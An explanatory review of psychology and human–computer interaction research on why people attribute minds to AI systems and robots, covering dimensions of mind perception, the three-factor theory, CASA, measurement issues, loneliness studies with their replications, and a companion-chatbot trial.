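# What makes people see minds and intentions in AI systems, and what it does to their trust

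## What it means to see a mind in a machine, and how it is measured

People often treat AI systems as though they had minds. They thank a chatbot, ask what it thinks of a plan, or feel that it understood them. Researchers in psychology and human–computer interaction study when people do this, what causes it, and whether it makes them more likely to trust the system's output. Most recent work concerns chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text to produce text. The theories are older and come from research on robots, desktop computers, animals and gods.

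A user pastes a cover letter into a chatbot and asks for a shorter version. The output includes a tighter letter, a remark that the second paragraph had repeated the first, and the closing line "Good luck, and I hope to hear how the interview goes." The user might conclude that the chatbot knew the paragraph was redundant, that it wants her to get the job, or that it would feel something if she didn't. These are different attributions, and a person can make one without the others. She can also type "thank you" without making any of them.

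### What counts as seeing a mind

Mind attribution means judging that something can think, intend or feel, whether or not it can. It is one form of anthropomorphism, which means giving any human characteristic to something that is not human. Giving a car a man's name is anthropomorphism, while believing that the car resents cold mornings is also mind attribution.

A machine can look human without anyone attributing a mind to it. In *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, Phillips and de Visser (2026) criticize research on robots for repeatedly conflating humanlikeness with anthropomorphism. They define humanlikeness as the extent to which a machine's design includes elements meant to mimic people, whereas anthropomorphism is an inference made by the observer. Their example is a robot with eyes that moves away when a person approaches. One observer may think the robot is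 frightened and another that it is politely making way, so people can attribute quite different mental states to the same design and movement. An engineer who knows that the "eyes" cannot see may attribute none at all. A humanlike face is best thought of as a cue, meaning a feature of the system, its setting or its description that can change mind attribution. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular cue has that effect.

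People also talk about machines as if they had minds without meaning it literally. A user who writes that the chatbot "got confused" may just be using the shortest phrase available. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, calls such attributions ironic. They resemble the way a reader feels for a character in a novel without believing that the character exists. Unironic attributions are ones a person would sincerely endorse on reflection. Shevlin concedes that the line is blurry. Many people who use chatbots as friends or partners seem to be at least half playing, and some may not know whether they mean it. This makes measurement difficult, because people answering a questionnaire have to pick a number even if they are unsure.

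A person can see a chatbot as highly capable of thought without trusting it, and still check every line it produces. Trust here means a stated or felt willingness to depend on a system. Reliance means acting on the system's output, which researchers can observe. Deference means accepting the system's judgement over one's own when the two conflict.

### Agency and experience

Before 2007, researchers generally assumed that people judge minds on a single scale, from less mind to more. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) tested this assumption with online surveys. Respondents compared 13 characters in pairs, 78 pairs in all. The characters included a fetus, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey on mental capacities covered only one capacity, such as whether a five-year-old girl is more or less able to feel pain than a chimpanzee.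 The 2,399 completed surveys covered 18 capacities and six personal judgements, such as which character the respondent liked more.

The researchers then ran a factor analysis, a technique for finding groups of ratings that rise and fall together. If the characters that score high on pain also score high on fear and hunger, one underlying number per character can stand in for all three. Gray and colleagues averaged each character's scores on each capacity, correlated the capacities across the characters, and extracted the factors. A factor's eigenvalue measures how much of the variation it accounts for. Each capacity contributes 1 to the total, so the total for 18 capacities is 18. Two factors had eigenvalues above 1, and the researchers named them experience (15.85, or 88% of the total) and agency (1.46, or 8%).

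Experience covered hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. Agency covered self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. People rated God high in agency and low in experience. The two dimensions also differed in how strongly they correlated with moral judgements. How much punishment people thought a character deserved for causing a death correlated at 0.82 with agency and only 0.22 with experience, while reluctance to harm a character correlated at 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency. The evidence that agency is a separate dimension is fairly limited, however, because experience alone accounts for 88% of the variation and the correlations are based on only 13 characters.

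Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, accepted the result of the 2007 survey but not its usual interpretation. In that survey, one person ranked the characters for joy, another ranked them for pain, and the analysis found that the rankings were similar. This shows how people sort beings, but not which capacities they think belong together. Weisman and colleagues instead had each participant rate an entity on 40 capacities, from 0 to 6. They started with a beetle and a robot, because people disagree about what either can do, and later expanded the set to 21 entities, from a stapler to an adult human.

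All four studies by Weisman and colleagues produced three factors. Body covered states such as hunger, pain and tiredness. Heart covered embarrassment, pride and guilt, along with telling right from wrong and self-restraint. Mind covered remembering, recognizing someone, seeing, hearing and working toward a goal. These factors split both of the older dimensions, agency and experience. Sight, which is a kind of experience, was grouped with memory, and self-restraint was grouped with guilt. This matters for machines because participants readily granted a robot sight and a sense of temperature but refused it free will and moral knowledge, a pattern that "some agency, hardly any experience" describes badly. Yet when Weisman and colleagues ran the original comparison task on 248 new people, agency and experience reappeared. Both structures therefore replicate, and which one appears depends on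 the question participants are asked.

Work on AI has not settled the number either. *Investigating the Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2023), with 181 participants, supports two. In *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, ratings of a robot first fell into three factors, and the researchers then forced the analysis to give two. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) reports three. It also reports correlations of 0.78 to 0.89 among ratings of an AI's mind, autonomy and sentience, which is close to measuring one thing three times. (That experiment deliberately changed how sentient the AI seemed, and a manipulation that moves all the ratings together will inflate their correlations.)

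Studies agree more on which mental capacities people attribute to chatbots than on how many dimensions those capacities form. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, asked 470 US adults with at most a basic knowledge of AI to rate LLMs on 40 capacities, from 1 to 7. Mind items averaged 4.68, well above heart items (2.63) and body items (1.66). The researchers had sorted the items into these groups beforehand, mostly by the 2017 results, so the averages can't show that three is the right number of dimensions. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) cites an earlier finding that people rate ChatGPT higher in agency than in experience. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* suggests this is partly because people build machines to compute and plan, so they can attribute agency to a machine and still think of it as a machine, which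 is harder to do with feelings. The user with the cover letter will probably accept that the chatbot "knew" about the redundant paragraph well before she accepts that a rejection would sadden it.

### The intentional stance and the three-factor theory

People can attribute mental states to a thing with little commitment to the belief that it has a mind. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, describe it as a strategy for both predicting and explaining. Theriault and Young (2014) stress that the definition does not restrict the strategy to things that can really have minds. People can think of a clock as having a mind of its own while understanding that a mind may need a brain.

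The user in the example could also predict the chatbot's next output mechanically, from the words that its training makes likely, or functionally, from what the tool is for. Neither helps much if she wants to know what will happen when she types "make it less stiff". Treating the chatbot as something that has understood her and is trying to comply is quicker and usually works. Some talk of minds is therefore just an efficient way to predict behavior, so detecting the intentional stance doesn't by itself show that someone believes the machine has a mind.

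Dennett's idea leaves open when people take up the stance and when they drop it. *On seeing human* (2007), by Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo, addresses the wider question of when people anthropomorphize and names three psychological causes. The first is elicited agent knowledge, which is what a person knows about humans, called to mind by an object and applied to it. People know a great deal about humans, so they readily use this knowledge to make sense of anything else that acts. The second is effectance motivation, the wish to understand, predict and control one's surroundings, an idea that Waytz's chapter *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* traces to a 1959 paper by White. Treating a baffling machine as an agent gives a person at least some way to make sense of it. The third is sociality motivation, the wish for social contact, which a lonely person may find in an object.

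| Factor | Mind attribution should rise when | Mind attribution should fall when |
|---|---|---|
| Elicited agent knowledge | the system looks, moves or talks like a person, so that knowledge of people comes to mind and seems to fit | the person has other knowledge to use, such as how the system works |
| Effectance motivation | the system is hard to predict, or the person badly needs to predict it | the system behaves as expected, or the person already feels in control |
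| Sociality motivation | the person is lonely or feels left out | the person has enough contact with other people |

Experiments test the two motives directly by making people feel lonely or taking away their sense of control. The predictions specify the direction of an effect but not its size, so a tiny effect is as consistent with them as a large one. An experiment can also easily change more than one factor at once. A chatbot with erratic output is harder to predict but may also remind people of a moody human, so a rise in attribution could come from effectance motivation or from elicited agent knowledge. Epley and his co-authors addressed consequences as well as causes. Their 2010 article *Social Cognition Unbound* argues that seeing an agent as humanlike affects whether it can influence people, whether they hold it accountable and whether they think it deserves moral care.

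### Social rules without belief

A rival account, known as Computers Are Social Actors (CASA), holds that belief in a machine's mind has little to do with how people treat it. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) drew on thirty-five studies in which people responded to computers, television and pictures by the rules of ordinary social and physical life. They defined anthropomorphism as the mistaken belief that an object is human, and considered it rare. People in their studies knew that a computer has no feelings but still treated it socially. Reeves and Nass explained this by evolution. They argued that the social response is automatic because, for nearly all of human history, anything that acted socially was a person, and that suppressing it takes effort that people cannot sustain when tired or busy. Nass and Moon (2000) called the process mindless, meaning that a cue triggers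 an overlearned habit, such as returning a favour, without people considering what they are responding to.

Its best-known experiment, published in 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. People tend to judge someone's work more kindly when that person is the one asking for their opinion. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, describes the procedure. Students worked through 20 facts on a desktop computer and took a 12-question test. They then read an on-screen assessment, which praised the computer's own performance as a tutor. One group rated the computer on the same machine, and another rated it on an identical machine in the next room. The program had no face, voice or name, and never used the word "I". Ratings averaged 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other, with ten people in each group.

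Users' politeness is consistent with both accounts, so it can't show which is right. A study that measured social behaviour and sincere attribution of mind in the same people would help separate them. Suppose a designer adds a cue that makes users kinder to a chatbot. If mind attribution causes the kindness, users' sincere ratings of the chatbot's mind should also rise, and the users whose ratings rise most should be the kindest. If social rules cause it, kindness should rise while the ratings stay flat, and it should rise most among distracted users. Under the social-rules account, knowledge of computers should make no difference, since Reeves and Nass expressly included technology experts.

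Direct tests of this kind have mostly given mixed results. *Deep mind in social responses to technologies* (Xu, Chen and Huang, 2022) reviews several. In an experiment Lee published in 2010, more humanlike computer agents were no better at flattering people, which counts against belief as the cause. But people under mental load grew more suspicious of the computer's feedback, when a mindless response should have made them easier to flatter. Kim and Sundar found in 2012 that people denied treating a website as humanlike and yet credited it with personal features. In the same article, *Anthropomorphism of computers*, they also question why anthropomorphism has to be a conscious belief. If people can attribute a mind without reflecting on it, a denial on a questionnaire no longer favours the social-rules account. Xu and colleagues' own study used 834 participants' judgements to map how technologies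 differ in seeming socially present and trustworthy, and mindless processing explained the map better than mindful processing did. Lombard and Xu suggest unifying the two explanations. They are probably right, though a unified theory is harder to refute.

Another kind of test keeps the conversation the same and changes only what people believe about the partner. Schechtman reported such an experiment in 2003, in which some participants thought scripted text replies came from a program and others thought they came from a person next door. Those who thought they were talking to a person did far more to build a relationship. Similarly, Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people tried harder to defer to and appease an interviewer labelled human than one labelled computer. The label should not have mattered if media equal real life, as Reeves and Nass claimed. The results are still compatible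 with the weaker claim that people treat machines socially, though less so than they treat other people.

In 2022 Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment with 132 people, following the original scripts, and both groups averaged 5.7. The original gap was around one and a half standard deviations, so a study of this size would almost certainly have detected it. Heyselaar concludes that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new. If so, experience does matter, contrary to the original claim. The three-factor theory can readily explain why, since people who have grown up with computers know plenty about them and can use that knowledge instead of what they know about people.

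But a single null result thirty years later can't show that the effect faded. The first experiment may have overstated it, as experiments with ten people per group easily do. Heyselaar also notes that participants today may assume that all computers share data, in which case both groups may have been polite. And a desktop tutor that prints canned text is very different from a chatbot. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, from 2026, takes the replication into account but still predicts social responses to chatbots, because they are newer and give stronger social cues. But people don't always treat newer machines as they treat humans. In *One size fits all?*, also from 2026, participants were less considerate toward robots than toward humans, even after the researchers adapted the task to robots.

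### How researchers measure it

Most of the evidence comes from rating scales. People find it hard to report what they think an AI system is, as *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) notes, so researchers ask about many particular capacities and combine the answers. The answers depend on how participants understand the words. In the 2017 studies, "holding beliefs" was grouped with guilt and pride rather than with memory, and Weisman and colleagues suspect that participants took "beliefs" to mean moral convictions. If so, a high score on that item does not show that people think the robot represents facts. Some scales also combine things that should be measured separately. Phillips and de Visser point out that the anthropomorphism part of the Godspeed questionnaire, a set of rating scales for robots, combines items about how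 human a robot looks with items about what people attribute to it. A robot with a more humanlike face could therefore score higher even if people saw no more mind in it.

A worse problem is that asking people whether a chatbot is conscious may give them an idea they had never considered. Shevlin describes a study in which participants read an introductory description of consciousness and then rated how probable it was that ChatGPT has conscious experiences. About two thirds gave an answer above zero, a figure that includes anyone who had no view and put down 2% out of caution. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* cites another survey, which defined sentience as the capacity for positive and negative experiences and found that 10% of people believed ChatGPT is sentient. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the samples and definitions differ, but a gap this wide is a reason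 to be careful about quoting either as the share of people who see a conscious mind in a chatbot.

Free description avoids the suggestion by asking people to describe something, such as the well-known film of moving triangles and circles, in their own words. But people can use mental language without believing that the thing they describe has a mind. Freire and colleagues note that the verb in a sentence like "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" already casts the system as an agent, whatever the speaker believes. Reeves and Nass describe a research team that presented a one-legged hopping robot to a room of computer specialists. The team said that the robot had a personality and accepted punishment, but nobody there seemed to think that it had human attributes. A researcher coding a transcript of the presentation would still have recorded a good deal of mind attribution.

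Reeves and Nass preferred to observe behaviour because they thought people cannot report social responses they are unaware of. Behaviour is harder to fake than questionnaire answers, but also harder to interpret. If people rate a computer more highly when they answer on that same computer, the higher ratings might come from belief, habitual courtesy or, in 2022, assumptions about the cloud. Some tasks test more specifically whether people attribute a mind. In a Sally-Anne test, which psychologists devised for children, an object moves while a character is out of the room, and the observer has to say where the character will look for it. With a robot as the character, the test shows whether people expect the machine to act on a false belief. According to *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026), most indirect measures of this sort disagree with what people say when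 researchers ask them outright whether the machine has a mind. The indirect tasks may detect attributions that people won't admit to, or they may equally detect people taking the intentional stance without believing that the machine has a mind.

Reeves and Nass used brain-wave recordings to study what people "could not otherwise describe". They report that motion in a picture, especially motion toward the viewer, activates the brain as if the moving object were there. This is evidence about how the brain processes the picture, but it doesn't establish how the viewer interprets the object. Similarly, if a chatbot produced brain activity resembling the response to a person, that wouldn't establish how the user interprets the chatbot, because one pattern of activity can accompany several different mental processes.

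## Experiments on loneliness and the wish for company

There are three separate claims about loneliness and chatbots: lonely people see more mind in chatbots, lonely people seek them out, and talking to them changes how lonely a person feels. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a lonely man might talk to a chatbot every evening because it is always available, and still regard it as a clever text generator. Most experiments test the first claim, which follows from sociality motivation in the three-factor theory.

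### Gadgets, gods and pets

The standard evidence comes from *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction* (Epley, Akalis and colleagues, 2008), which reports three studies. In the first, participants answered questions about their own loneliness and judged whether certain gadgets had a mind of their own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions. Lonelier people attributed more of these traits to the gadgets. The questions measured chronic loneliness, which is how lonely someone generally is, so the result is a correlation and doesn't establish the cause. For example, people who live alone might talk to their appliances more whether or not they mind living alone.

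In the other two studies, the researchers tried to make people feel lonely for the length of a session. In Study 2, they had 99 Chicago students complete a personality profile and then gave them a "future life prediction" supposedly based on it. Some students were told that they would end up alone, and others that they could expect rewarding relationships. Those with the bleak forecast reported stronger belief in supernatural agents. The researchers themselves considered the effect modest, writing that disconnection "does not turn atheists into fundamentalists". It's also unclear whether the bleak forecast strengthened belief, the happy one weakened it, or both.

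In Study 3, Harvard students watched film clips meant to make them feel lonely, afraid or neither, then picked three of 14 traits to describe a pet or another animal they were close to. Lonely students were more likely to pick traits such as thoughtful, considerate and sympathetic. Frightened students were not, which suggests that it takes more than a bad mood to produce the effect. But the task shows only which traits students found most apt. A student could choose "sympathetic" over another trait without crediting the animal with more mind overall.

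None of the 2008 studies made people lonely and then asked them about a machine. Study 1 asked about machines but only measured loneliness, while Studies 2 and 3 induced loneliness and asked about gods and pets. Later summaries sometimes mix up these studies. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, write that people who expected to end up alone ascribed more mind to AI agents, but the experiment that led people to expect this measured their belief in supernatural beings.

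### The same correlation in larger samples

Study 1 was also very small. John Protzko, who reviewed the plan for a later replication, gives the sample as 20 people in a review that appears in Chambers (2022), *Are loneliness and free will beliefs associated with anthropomorphism?*

A correlation measured in only 20 people is imprecise, as the Fisher transformation shows. A correlation r can't exceed 1, so its sampling error is lopsided. The transformation converts r into z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], whose error is roughly normal with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) for n people. With 20 people, a positive r has to reach 0.44 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If r is 0.50, for example, z is 0.549 and its standard error is 1/√17, or 0.243. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a range for z of 0.074 to 1.025, which converts back to a 95% interval for r of 0.07 to 0.77. With 885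 people and the same r, the standard error drops to 0.034 and the interval runs from 0.45 to 0.55.

| People in the study | Smallest significant r | 95% interval if r = 0.50 | 95% interval if r = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.07 to 0.77 | −0.36 to 0.52 |
| 178 | 0.15 | 0.38 to 0.60 | −0.05 to 0.24 |
| 885 | 0.07 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.03 to 0.16 |

If the true correlation is 0.10, a study of 20 people can reach significance only if its estimate is more than four times the true value. Study 1's result was therefore consistent with a positive link of almost any size, and its estimate was probably too high even if the link is real.

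Two later replications, with samples of 178 and 885 people, had different results. Bartz, Tchalova and Fenerci (2016), in *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism*, tested the 178 people and again found that lonelier people were more willing to credit gadgets with free will. One gadget used in this line of research is an alarm clock that moves away from the sleeper, who has to get up to turn it off. With 178 people, a correlation of 0.15 is enough for statistical significance, so a much weaker link than the original could have counted as a replication.

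Bartz and her co-authors also ran an experiment, which the Association for Psychological Science describes in *Thinking of Loved Ones Lessens Our Need to “Reconnect” Through Anthropomorphism*. Participants who thought about a person they were close to attributed fewer human traits to the gadgets than those who thought about an acquaintance. This is better evidence for sociality motivation than the correlation, because the researchers changed people's sense of connection and the ratings of machines changed with it.

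Attachment anxiety, the worry that the people one depends on will not be there, predicted anthropomorphism better than loneliness did. *An examination of dispositional social needs, agent knowledge, and two dimensions of product anthropomorphism* cites further research linking anxious attachment to anthropomorphism, and adds that the link with loneliness is weak among people with an avoidant style who don't meet their need to belong by anthropomorphizing. Anxiously attached people want closeness and fear losing it, while lonely people may have given up on it.

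The largest study is a Registered Report, meaning that a journal or review body accepted the design before the data existed. Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024), in *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*, recruited US adults through MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept 885 after exclusions. They had planned for about 1,000, far more than a standard calculation required, because published effects tend to be too large. Participants rated gadgets, pets and supernatural beings, which covered the subject matter of all three 2008 studies, but the study only measured loneliness and did not induce it. Xiao and colleagues report "weak-to-no empirical support" for the link with chronic loneliness. Participants' ratings of the gadgets were, however, predicted by how controllable they thought the gadgets were. Chambers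 (2024), the editor who handled the report, calls the findings broadly a non-replication in *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism*.

With 885 people, even a correlation of 0.07 would have been significant, so the sample size is unlikely to explain the result. The ratings are a more likely explanation. In their answer to Protzko, which Peer Community in Registered Reports published as *Reply to PCIRR S2 decision letter reviews #750*, the replicators acknowledge "floor responses", meaning many answers at or near the bottom of the scale. If nearly everyone says that an alarm clock has no free will at all, lonely and contented people give nearly the same answers, and a correlation is hard to detect. The different measures also correlated poorly with one another, so the tendency to see a mind in a gadget may differ from the tendency to see one in a dog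 or an angel.

The original article did not report the average ratings for gadgets, so we can't tell whether people had become less willing to see minds in them since 2008. The 2016 sample may have been more willing. Tchalova told Vice, in *Lonely people are more likely to see objects as humanlike*, that only 13% of participants saw no human traits in the gadgets. But a person who rates an alarm clock one point above the minimum for intentions counts as seeing a human trait in it, even though that rating is still very low.

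The replicators had reused the original gadgets, and Protzko predicted that critics would call these out of date. If the team had used newer gadgets and still found no effect, he thought critics would have said that it wasn't a replication. He called this the "updating materials trap" and urged the team to point it out prominently. They did, adding that both complaints can be legitimate but are easy to make once the outcome is known. They would prefer that researchers compare many replications, with old and new materials, to see whether the choice matters.

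They are right that nobody should dismiss the study on this ground alone, but the objection does limit what the study can show about AI. A gadget that seemed lively in 2008 may now be an ordinary appliance, and a null result about appliances carries over poorly to a chatbot that can answer questions about itself. A new study could test the objection by showing the same people old gadgets and current chatbots. Outdated materials would be a good explanation of the null result if loneliness predicted the ratings of the chatbots alone, but not if it predicted neither set of ratings.

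Chronic loneliness may still have a small link to anthropomorphism. *Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies* reports that, in a sample of adults, loneliness correlated at 0.22 with how much people anthropomorphize now, at −0.01 with how much they remember doing so as children, and at 0.08 with the two combined. If the theory is right, present loneliness should go with present anthropomorphism, as it did here. But a correlation of 0.22 means that loneliness accounts for about 5% of the differences between people in how much they anthropomorphize now, and the questionnaire is not specifically about machines.

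The evidence on induced loneliness is thinner. The Open Science Collaboration, a large project that repeated published psychology experiments, reran the test of supernatural belief. A review hosted by Peer Community in Registered Reports summarizes the 2015 result as insufficient evidence that participants in the disconnection condition believed more. The replication had 78 participants. If they were split evenly, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.64 standard deviations and could easily have missed a smaller one. Phillips and de Visser nevertheless present the loneliness hypothesis as supported, citing the positive studies and the 2016 experiment.

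### Robots

A robot that moves and responds is closer to a chatbot than an alarm clock is, but studies of robots disagree even on whether loneliness makes people anthropomorphize them more or less. In *Loneliness makes the heart grow fonder (of robots)* (Eyssel and Reich, 2013), a two-page conference paper, people who wrote about a time they had felt lonely then anthropomorphized a robot more. This study induced loneliness before people judged a machine, which the 2008 studies did not do.

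Jung and Hahn (2023), in *Social Robots As Companions for Lonely Hearts*, contrasted that finding with a study in which people with higher chronic loneliness anthropomorphized a humanlike robot less and were less willing to accept it. They suspected that the results conflicted because the robot in this study looked more like a machine than the robot in the other. To test this, they randomly assigned 137 participants, mostly in their early twenties, to watch a video of about 90 seconds in which a person interacted with one of three robots. The humanlike NAO spoke and gestured, the doglike AIBO barked and wagged its tail, and the machinelike Robomaster, a small vehicle, beeped and flashed its lights. Participants completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a standard 20-item questionnaire, before watching the video.

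Each standard deviation of loneliness was associated with 0.20 standard deviations more perceived experience (the capacity to feel) in the humanlike robot, but the interval (−0.05 to 0.59) included zero. The slope for the doglike robot was about −0.30, which is 0.50 lower than for the humanlike robot, a barely significant difference (interval −1.08 to −0.06). The slope for the machinelike robot was 0.29 lower than for the humanlike robot, but this difference was not significant. Loneliness had no detectable effect on perceived agency for any of the robots.

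These results give little support to the explanation that led to the study. It predicted that the machinelike robot would differ most clearly from the humanlike one, and it did not. The study also did not clearly show that lonely people saw more mind in the humanlike robot. Only about 45 people watched each robot, and the statistical interaction barely reached significance, so it may not replicate. Average ratings of experience were again near the floor, at 2.1 for the doglike and humanlike robots and 1.5 for the machinelike one, on a scale that starts at 1.

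*Social connectedness amplifies the tendency to attribute human traits to robots* (Hedrih, 2023) describes three studies from China in which people who felt more connected to others attributed more human traits to robots, while people who felt disconnected did not differ from controls. None of the participants met a robot. Sociality motivation predicts the opposite, and in the 2016 experiment, thinking about a close person lowered the ratings of gadgets.

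The three-factor theory fits both results, which is a weakness here. Thinking about a friend may satisfy the wish for company, which should reduce mind attribution. But it also brings people to mind, which should increase attribution through elicited agent knowledge. Unless researchers measure which of these happened, they can't use either outcome to test the theory. A future experiment could have one group think about a warm relationship and another think neutrally about people, such as strangers on a train. Both groups would have people in mind, but only the first should feel less need for company.

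### Why the results might disagree

Chronic and induced loneliness may work differently. Someone who feels left out for an afternoon looks for a way to reconnect, while someone who has been lonely for years may have learned to expect little from others. Guingrich and Graziano cite research linking chronic loneliness to distrust and less motivation to engage. This would explain why Eyssel and Reich found an effect when they induced a memory of loneliness, while the Registered Report found almost none with chronic loneliness. It doesn't explain why Bartz and colleagues found a correlation with chronic loneliness, or why the disconnected participants in the Chinese studies didn't differ from the controls. The only positive evidence that induced loneliness affects how people see machines is one short conference paper. A proper test would measure chronic loneliness, induce loneliness in a random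 half of the sample, and have everyone judge the same machine.

Another proposal is that lonely people are wary. *Older adults' social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts*, published in 2026, draws on work linking loneliness to vigilance for social threats, and notes that this vigilance matters most where rejection is possible. If so, a humanlike robot might unsettle a lonely person, while a pet or a gadget would not. Consumer research has found a similar pattern. In *When lonely people encounter anthropomorphic products*, 186 participants judged cellphones. People who weren't lonely liked the most humanlike design best, while lonely people preferred a moderate degree of humanlikeness to a high or low one. These are preferences, however, and people can avoid a humanlike phone without attributing less mind to it.

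Wariness is a poor explanation for the results from the robot videos. If it were the cause, loneliness should reduce attribution most for the humanlike robot, but the slope there was, if anything, positive. The negative slope appeared for the robot dog, a toy that barks and wags its tail and is unlikely to seem threatening. Wariness also can't explain the null result for gadgets and pets in the Registered Report, since neither is likely to reject anyone.

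Guingrich and Graziano suggest that loneliness scales measure the wrong thing, an explanation that fits more of the evidence. The theory is about the wish for contact, but questionnaires such as the UCLA scale measure whether people feel left out or lack companionship, and someone can feel all of this and still want to be left alone. If the wish for contact is what matters, loneliness should predict mind attribution only in samples where lonely people also want company, and results should vary between studies. The earlier finding on attachment anxiety gave some support to this explanation. Guingrich and Graziano measured both loneliness and the wish for company in the same people, who then used a chatbot for three weeks.

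### Three weeks with a companion chatbot

The researchers recruited 183 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and randomly assigned them to two daily tasks. One group chatted with Replika, a companion chatbot offered as a friend or partner. The other played word games such as Wordle. Both tasks took at least ten minutes a day for 21 days, and participants sent time-stamped screenshots as proof. On average, they completed the task 6.6 days a week. The analyses cover the 155 people who finished, 78 with the chatbot and 77 with the games.

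On day 1, before they knew their task, participants completed the UCLA loneliness scale and a three-item scale of the desire to connect. On the second scale, they rated how much they wanted or needed someone to talk to, support and company "right now". On days 7, 14 and 21, they rated the chatbot or the games on 22 items covering experience, agency, consciousness and general human likeness, so the score is somewhat broader than mind attribution.

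Loneliness on day 1 did not predict how much people anthropomorphized the chatbot. The rank correlation, which compares people's order rather than their raw scores, was 0.03 for loneliness and 0.40 for the desire to connect. With 78 people, the Fisher method gives 95% intervals of about −0.20 to 0.25 for loneliness and 0.20 to 0.57 for the desire to connect. The difference is unlikely to be chance, though the study could have missed a modest effect of loneliness.

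Some people give high ratings to everything, which could produce a correlation like this without any link to chatbots. The word games help rule that out. Participants attributed some mental qualities to the games, perhaps treating them as opponents, but the desire to connect correlated with those ratings at only 0.07. The wish for company seems to make people attribute more mental qualities to things that can pass for company, which word games can't.

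This part of the study is correlational because the researchers randomly assigned the task, not the desire to connect. People who wanted company may also have held different views of AI from the start. To check this, Guingrich and Graziano tested 29 measures from day 1 as predictors of anthropomorphism. Their more conservative model, a regression that shrinks weak predictors toward zero, kept six of them and explained 35% of the variation. The desire to connect was among the six, but its coefficient of 0.03 was the smallest, well below those for positive attitudes toward AI (0.25 and 0.15) and belief in AI agency (0.11). The ranking is rough because the coefficients depend on the scales used, but people's existing views of AI appear to have mattered at least as much as their desire for company.

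People who anthropomorphized the chatbot more also reported that it had a larger impact on their social interactions and close relationships (0.52), and this impact was mostly positive. Guingrich and Graziano used a mediation model to estimate how much of the link between the desire to connect and the reported impact ran through anthropomorphism, and found that about 57% did. This estimate is valid only if the desire to connect increases anthropomorphism, which then increases the reported impact. People who enjoyed their chats could equally have come to anthropomorphize the chatbot more because they felt it was helping. On a separate 18-item scale of social health, people who anthropomorphized more did not differ from the rest, so the benefit may be largely perceived.

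The trial can support causal conclusions only about differences between the two groups, which bear on whether chatbots change loneliness. Over 21 days, the groups did not differ detectably in loneliness or social health. The chatbot group did report a stronger desire to connect on day 7 (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and day 14 (1.94 against 1.49), but not on day 21. Ten minutes with Replika may have increased people's desire for company, or the games may have reduced it. If Replika increased it, the wish for company could be partly a result of using a chatbot as well as a reason for seeing more of a mind in it.

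Other evidence looks more favourable to chatbots. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* covers research on severely lonely Chinese students, who were less lonely after one, three and five months of using the chatbot. But people with extreme scores tend to drift back toward the average whatever they do, so the students' improvement is hard to interpret without a comparison group of similar students who had no chatbot. Loneliness also fell slightly in a four-week trial of ChatGPT, but the same caution applies because everyone in the trial used the chatbot.

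The Princeton trial could hardly show whether lonely people seek out chatbots, since the researchers chose who got one. Of those who answered a follow-up survey four weeks after the trial, 22% had kept using Replika, compared with 62% for the word games. People who find a companion chatbot for themselves may be quite different. Data & Society's *All the Lonely People* (2025) reports interviews with people who use LLMs for companionship or emotional support. Asked when in the day they turned to them, they usually answered, "When I'm alone." Some wanted relief from being alone, but others wanted a break from overstimulation and other people's demands. These interviews also can't show that lonely people are more likely to become users, because the researchers didn't interview lonely people who had never tried using LLMs this way.

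Among older viewers of television shopping channels, lonelier people are more likely to form a one-sided bond with the hosts, according to a study cited in the 2026 paper on virtual humans. Yet every viewer, lonely or not, knows that the hosts have minds. So even if lonelier people are also more likely to bond with a chatbot, it wouldn't follow that they see more mind in it.

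## Experiments on unpredictability and the need for control

The three-factor theory includes two motives, the wish for company and effectance motivation, which is the need to predict and control the things around us. A driver whose car keeps stalling wants to know what it will do next, whether or not she is lonely. Experiments on effectance motivation used machines more often than experiments on the wish for company did, and most of those with machines found that people see more mind in a machine they can't predict. It is harder to show that the need to predict is the cause, because an erratic machine differs from a reliable one in other ways too.

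### From a failed prediction to an intention

*Causes and consequences of mind perception* (2010) gives the example of a car that seems mindless when it responds to the driver in the usual way. If it lurches forward when she brakes, she can no longer explain its movement by what her foot did, and a mechanical explanation is no use to her unless she knows about engines. She can instead explain the lurch by attributing an intention to the car. Suppose she decides that it is sulking because she left it out in the frost. She can then expect it to behave after a night in the garage. That expectation may well be wrong, but she no longer feels that anything could happen.

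*Making Meaning by Seeing Human* traces this idea to the film of moving shapes that Heider and Simmel showed to 30 people in 1944. All but one described a human drama. Heider later wrote that the film is chaos if viewers see only movement but becomes a unified story once they see motives.

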